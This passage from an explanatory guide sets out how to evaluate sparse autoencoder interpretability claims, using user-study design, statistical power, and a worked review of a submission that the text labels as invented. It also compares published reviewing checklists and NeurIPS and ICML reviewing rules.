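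Participants saw either synthetic images or photographs, then chose which of two new photographs would activate a given part of the network more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% by guessing. Photographs also made them faster and more confident. A study that compared synthetic images only with guessing would therefore have reported a success. Participants gave mixed opinions on how easy the images were to interpret, which is a good reason to measure performance instead of asking people what they find helpful.

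The same design would work for SAEs. People could predict which texts activate a latent after seeing either its written description or a few example texts. This is still a proxy, because people rarely need to predict activations. A test of discovery should give analysts a fixed time to find flaws that someone else has planted in a dataset or model. One group would get the SAE and its descriptions, and the other search, clustering and a language model. Both groups need similar practice with their tools.

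A tool's score should be the number of real flaws found per hour. False leads should count against it, because a tool that produces many interesting stories will sometimes be right by luck. The organisers should plant several kinds of flaw, including some that don't correspond to particular words, or the test may be as easy as the biographies. If a method is meant to find problems that nobody has imagined, its developers shouldn't choose the flaws.

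Such studies need more people than one might expect. If 40% of analysts find a flaw with ordinary tools and 60% find it with an SAE, the rule of thumb used earlier for training runs gives

$$n \approx 16 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.2^2} = 100$$

analysts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having every analyst use both sets of tools, on different flaws and in random order, reduces this number because it removes differences in skill between people.

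Small studies can still check an automated judge. In Liu and colleagues' paper, two coauthors experienced with SAEs rated 40 latent interpretations without seeing the automated scores. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those scores. This agreement with experts doesn't show that the descriptions would help anyone else find a problem faster.

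## A worked review of an invented submission

The checks are easier to follow when a reviewer applies them all to one paper. The paper below is invented, along with its authors and results, but the noise figures, training times and conference rules used to judge it are real.

The authors propose a new SAE design. They train it on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens, and compare it with a BatchTopK SAE. In the abstract they claim that their design learns more interpretable features than existing SAEs.

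| Invented submission | Baseline | New SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| Settings tried | 1 (the defaults) | 12 |
| Training runs per setting | 1 | 1 |
| L0 | 80 | 80 |
| Explained variance | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.850 |

The baseline's last two scores are the averages Chanin measured on a public SAE for the same layer, so his noise figures should apply at least roughly.

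### Going through the checks

The submission claims that its design is more interpretable than "existing SAEs", but it compares the design only with BatchTopK, on two scores at one layer. The reviewer can therefore test only a narrower claim, that the new design beats BatchTopK on these scores at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

Both metrics are reasonable, since they distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. But the submission includes no null control, so we don't know how much of the 0.748 a null SAE of the same size would reach. Korznikov and colleagues got 0.64 from their frozen encoder, which had 73,728 latents.

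An empty SAE also scores higher on this test as it gets wider, because more latents could match a concept by chance. If the scores of random latents are normally distributed, the best of 65,536 lies about 8% further above the average than the best of 16,384. For a control that scores 0.64, which is 0.14 above guessing, the extra width adds about 0.01, more than a third of the reported gain.

**The trade-off curve.** There isn't one. The authors tested a single L0, so the two designs' curves could cross on either side of it.

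**Tuning.** The authors tried 12 settings for their own design and one for the baseline. If the settings made no difference and the probing scores varied only through evaluation noise, with a standard deviation of 0.009, the best of 12 runs would still beat a single run by about 0.015 on average (1.63 × 0.009). That is over half of the gain of 0.026. This estimate assumes the authors picked the best setting by its probing score, but they don't say whether they did.

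The new SAE has four times as many latents, so training it takes about four times as many operations, or 1.6 times as many if we include running the language model. Reconstruction and interpretability scores generally rise with the number of latents, so the improvement may come only from the extra latents.

**Random variation.** The gains of 0.026 in probing and 0.011 in interpretability are below Chanin's thresholds for single evaluations, which are 0.035 and 0.016. Two evaluations of the same SAE would differ by at least as much as these gains about one time in nine for probing and one time in eight for interpretability.

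The authors could fairly reply that both scores went up. If the two errors are independent, Fisher's method for combining p-values gives about a 2% chance of results this favourable from two equally good SAEs. This is decent evidence that one trained SAE scores higher than the other, but not that its design is better. On the same layer, Korznikov and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.026 across three training seeds for one-latent probing with a BatchTopK SAE. If that estimate is right, two runs of the same design would differ by at least 0.026 about half the time. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka variants on this metric, each of three seeds gave a different winner.

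Chance can't explain the 0.04 gain in explained variance, because Korznikov and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.001 for that measure.

**Breadth and practical use.** The authors tested the method on one layer of one model and on no practical task. This would be enough for the narrower claim, but not for the one in the abstract.

The difference in width is the most serious fault because it could explain all three gains, whereas noise could explain only two. The missing curve mostly limits how far the result extends.

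### What to ask the authors for

In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers for three to five questions that authors can act on. It encourages reviewers to state what would raise or lower their score, and asks them to explain what any new experiment would settle. ICML (2026), another large machine learning conference, also suggests three to five questions in its *Reviewer Instructions*, limited to those whose answers would probably change the evaluation or clear up something important.

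NeurIPS (2026) gave authors from 22 to 27 July to write their responses, followed by a week of discussion. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, so at that rate a group with a single GPU could train only about ten in those five days.

The table ranks possible requests by the probability that each would change the reviewer's verdict, divided by the GPU hours it would take. The probabilities and the GPU time for re-evaluation are guesses. The training times assume 12 hours for each full run.

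| Request | GPU-hours | Chance of changing the verdict | Chance per 10 GPU-hours | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of all 12 settings | 0 | 30% | Free | Rebuttal |
| Baseline with 65,536 latents | 12 | 60% | 50% | Rebuttal |
| Repeated evaluations and a random SAE | 10 | 40% | 40% | Rebuttal |
| Tuning the wide baseline | 25 | 40% | 16% | Rebuttal |
| Two more training runs of each design | 48 | 40% | 8% | Rebuttal |
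| Three more L0 values for each design | 72 | 50% | 7% | New submission |
| Three frozen controls | 36 | 20% | 6% | New submission |
| A second model, at two depths | 48 | 20% | 4% | New submission |

The first five requests add up to 95 GPU-hours, so they just fit. The exact percentages hardly matter for the requests at the top of the list, which take a few hours or none. The order of the last four is much less certain. The table omits a practical task because it would take weeks of people's time, and the authors need one only if they claim the method is useful.

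The reviewer could send the first five requests like this:

1. Please report the scores of all 12 settings and say which score you used to choose among them. If the average setting does no better than the baseline, the gain is probably due to tuning.
2. Please train the baseline with 65,536 latents on the same tokens at the same L0. If it matches the new SAE, the results don't support a better design, and you can skip the remaining requests.
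3. Please evaluate each SAE five times and report the averages. Please also add sae-probes with one latent, and score an SAE with random weights as a null control.
4. Please try 11 other settings for the wide baseline in runs of 50 million tokens, then train the best one at full length.
5. Please train both designs from two more random starts and report every run.

The third request takes little compute because it needs no training. Averaging five evaluations lowers the thresholds to about 0.013 and 0.006, so gains of the reported size would be detectable. Chanin found an even lower threshold, 0.004, for the one-latent version of sae-probes, about a ninth of the threshold for ordinary one-latent probing. The short runs in the fourth request are a compromise, since the best setting for 50 million tokens may not be the best for 500 million.

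The conference rules are another reason to leave the larger experiments for a new submission. NeurIPS lets authors report new results in a rebuttal, but they can't upload a revised paper, and the original submission remains the basis for the decision. They have 10,000 characters to answer each review and can't attach files, so the results have to fit in a small table. ICML allows 5,000 characters in each of three rounds.

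The reviewer can use the thresholds from Chanin's audit to interpret the gains, but shouldn't fault the authors for not knowing them. The audit came out in May, and NeurIPS treats papers that appeared after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous.

### Results from a revision

Suppose the authors carry out the first six requests and submit the paper again. Both designs now have 65,536 latents, 12 settings and three training runs at an L0 of 80. These results are also invented. The authors found standard deviations between training runs of 0.004, 0.015 and 0.006, and each threshold is 2.27 times the corresponding standard deviation.

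| Measure | Random weights | Baseline | New SAE | Gain | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.63 | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.63 | 0.738 | 0.742 | 0.004 | 0.034 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.69 | 0.846 | 0.848 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

At an L0 of 20, explained variance is 0.02 higher for the new SAE than for the baseline. At an L0 of 40, it is 0.77 for the new SAE and 0.75 for the baseline. The values are 0.82 and 0.81 at an L0 of 80, and both are 0.86 at 160.

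Most of the original gains are gone. The lead in one-latent probing fell from 0.026 to 0.004. The lead in explained variance at an L0 of 80 fell from 0.04 to 0.01 because the new baseline is wider and better tuned.

Two gains remain at an L0 of 80, in sae-probes and explained variance, and both are still significant under Holm's method with all four metrics counted. The authors can therefore claim that at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, their design reconstructs activations better than BatchTopK at L0 values from 20 to 80, and that at an L0 of 80 its single latents detect concepts slightly more accurately on sae-probes.

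They have to drop the claim about interpretability. The results don't show that the two designs are equally interpretable either, because the data are compatible with a true gain of up to about 0.016.

If the wide baseline had matched the new SAE on everything, the authors could still have said that their design works, since it easily beats random weights. NeurIPS has a category for negative results, but its *Reviewing Guidelines* (NeurIPS, 2026) require such results to be surprising and backed by deeper analysis, and few people would be surprised that a larger dictionary scores higher.

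### How much evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| It works at all | A clear win over a null control, on a metric that gives empty methods bad scores. One model is enough, and one training run if the gap is large. |
| It is better on this metric | A win over a strong rival with equal tuning and matched compute, larger than the variation between training runs. The authors name the model, and either test a range of L0 values or name the one they used. |
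| It is better in general | The same kind of win on several sound metrics, across the range of L0 and in models from different families. With the sign test, six wins out of six independent models are the minimum. |
| It is useful in practice | A win on a practical task, on new data, against the best rival of any kind, including simple ones such as prompting. If people are meant to use the method, they do better with it than with their usual tools. |

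The invented paper first claimed the third row with evidence for little more than the first. The revision reaches the second.

The last row doesn't require the third, because a method can be useful for one model without working in others.

### What published checklists would have caught

Several groups have published lists of what a good interpretability paper should contain. The table shows which faults in the invented submission each list would have exposed.

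| Fault | Frozen-control protocol | Five-point checklist | Three standards | NeurIPS paper checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague claim | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| No null control | Yes | No | No | No |
| Single L0 | No | No | No | No |
| Unequal tuning | No | No | No | Disclosure only |
| Unequal compute | No | No | No | Disclosure only |
| Gains within the noise | Partly | No | Partly | Disclosure only |
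| One model | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| No practical task | No | Yes | No | No |

Korznikov and colleagues advise training their three frozen controls alongside any new SAE, with several seeds where feasible. This frozen-control protocol tests whether a metric separates the new SAE from an SAE with random parts. It was not designed to test whether the new design beats a rival, so it would not have revealed that the baseline was untuned.

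The five-point checklist comes from Moshkovitz, Srinivas, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They ask for a precise definition of what the method should explain and for whom, claims that an experiment could refute, tests of whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour, a concrete application, and an evaluation with people doing the real task. If that evaluation isn't possible, they accept an automated score validated for the task.

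They based the list partly on a survey of 617 papers from three large conferences, in which a language model answered yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined their goal and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% of whom said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. The checklist suits these problems, but a paper could satisfy all five points and still compare a well-tuned method with an untuned one.

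*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* asks that claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. To be reproducible, an interpretation should hold on unfamiliar inputs as well as when training is repeated. In the paper's example, a neuron helps a translation model choose the masculine form for "doctor". If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either doctors or men. The model would be picking a gender based on profession only if the neuron represents doctors, and researchers need texts about men who aren't doctors or doctors who aren't men to find out. The same test would be useful for the latent descriptions in the invented paper, because their high scores may depend on the kind of text used to write them. But these standards apply to claims about a model, so they are of limited help in comparing two methods.

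The paper checklist that NeurIPS requires is the only one of the four that covers tuning and compute. Authors have to say how they chose their settings, what their error bars measure, how much compute each experiment took, and whether failed experiments took more. They don't have to give the baseline equal treatment, and NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" answer is typically not a reason for rejection.

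The answers also need checking. Korznikov and colleagues answered "yes" on error bars and wrote that they report variation across runs for all metrics, but their interpretability scores come from a single run. They also gave the compute hours per SAE but not the total the guidelines ask for.

None of the four lists includes a trade-off curve or equal tuning, although unequal tuning alone could have produced much of the invented submission's gain. Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML must rely on general questions, such as whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the experiments are well designed. A reviewer could find every fault in the table with these questions, but only by already knowing what to look for.

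### Whether strict standards bury new ideas

New methods are often badly tuned at first, while people may have spent years improving existing ones. Trying the same number of settings for each may still put the new method at a disadvantage, because the existing method's defaults already reflect some of that earlier work. For example, a reviewer who saw only the default results for function vectors might have dismissed the method, which did much better once Da Silva and colleagues tuned it.

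Existing metrics can also be the wrong test for a new idea. Requiring new designs to reconstruct better would have excluded Matryoshka SAEs, despite their strong results on absorption and RAVEL.

Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that quick experiments with new methods may lead to progress sooner than work on definitions and evaluation, as they did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in the rising accuracy on shared benchmarks, and that explainability has none. Without such a signal, reviewers have good reason to distrust small gains, but also a reason not to demand that a new idea win on current metrics before it is published, since those metrics may not reflect its value.

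The best reply to the objection is that authors can claim less. The standards in the claims table require evidence that matches the claim, and meeting the standard in the first row takes little work. The invented paper could have described its design, shown that it beats an SAE with random weights, and stated that the only other comparison was with a smaller, untuned baseline. The only extra work would have been evaluating the SAE with random weights, which requires no training.

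Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, takes a similar view of the five-point checklist, which he helped write. He doesn't think missing some of the points makes a paper bad, and says his own papers miss some too. The possible exception is falsifiability. Authors should consider removing claims that are hard to refute.

Conference rules partly support this reply. NeurIPS has a "Concept & Feasibility" category for very original ideas too large to validate in one paper, though the claims still need strong support. It also reminds area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, that new approaches can't match the best existing results at first. It asks them to steer authors away from unreasonable requests for experiments. ICML has reviewers rate soundness separately from significance, and holds high-impact ideas to the same soundness standard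 as modest ones.

If reviewers reject a careful paper because its gain is small or covers only one model, but accept one that makes bolder claims from the same evidence, authors will learn to exaggerate. Both conferences tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations. In the invented case, reviewers would therefore give the revised paper a high score for soundness, even if they score its gain of 0.014 low for significance.

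Fair comparisons also don't have to take much more compute. The authors spent roughly 150 GPU-hours testing 12 settings of their SAE and one of the baseline. Testing six settings of each, at the same width, would have taken about as long. They would probably have found a slightly worse version of their SAE, but they would have known whether it was better than the baseline.
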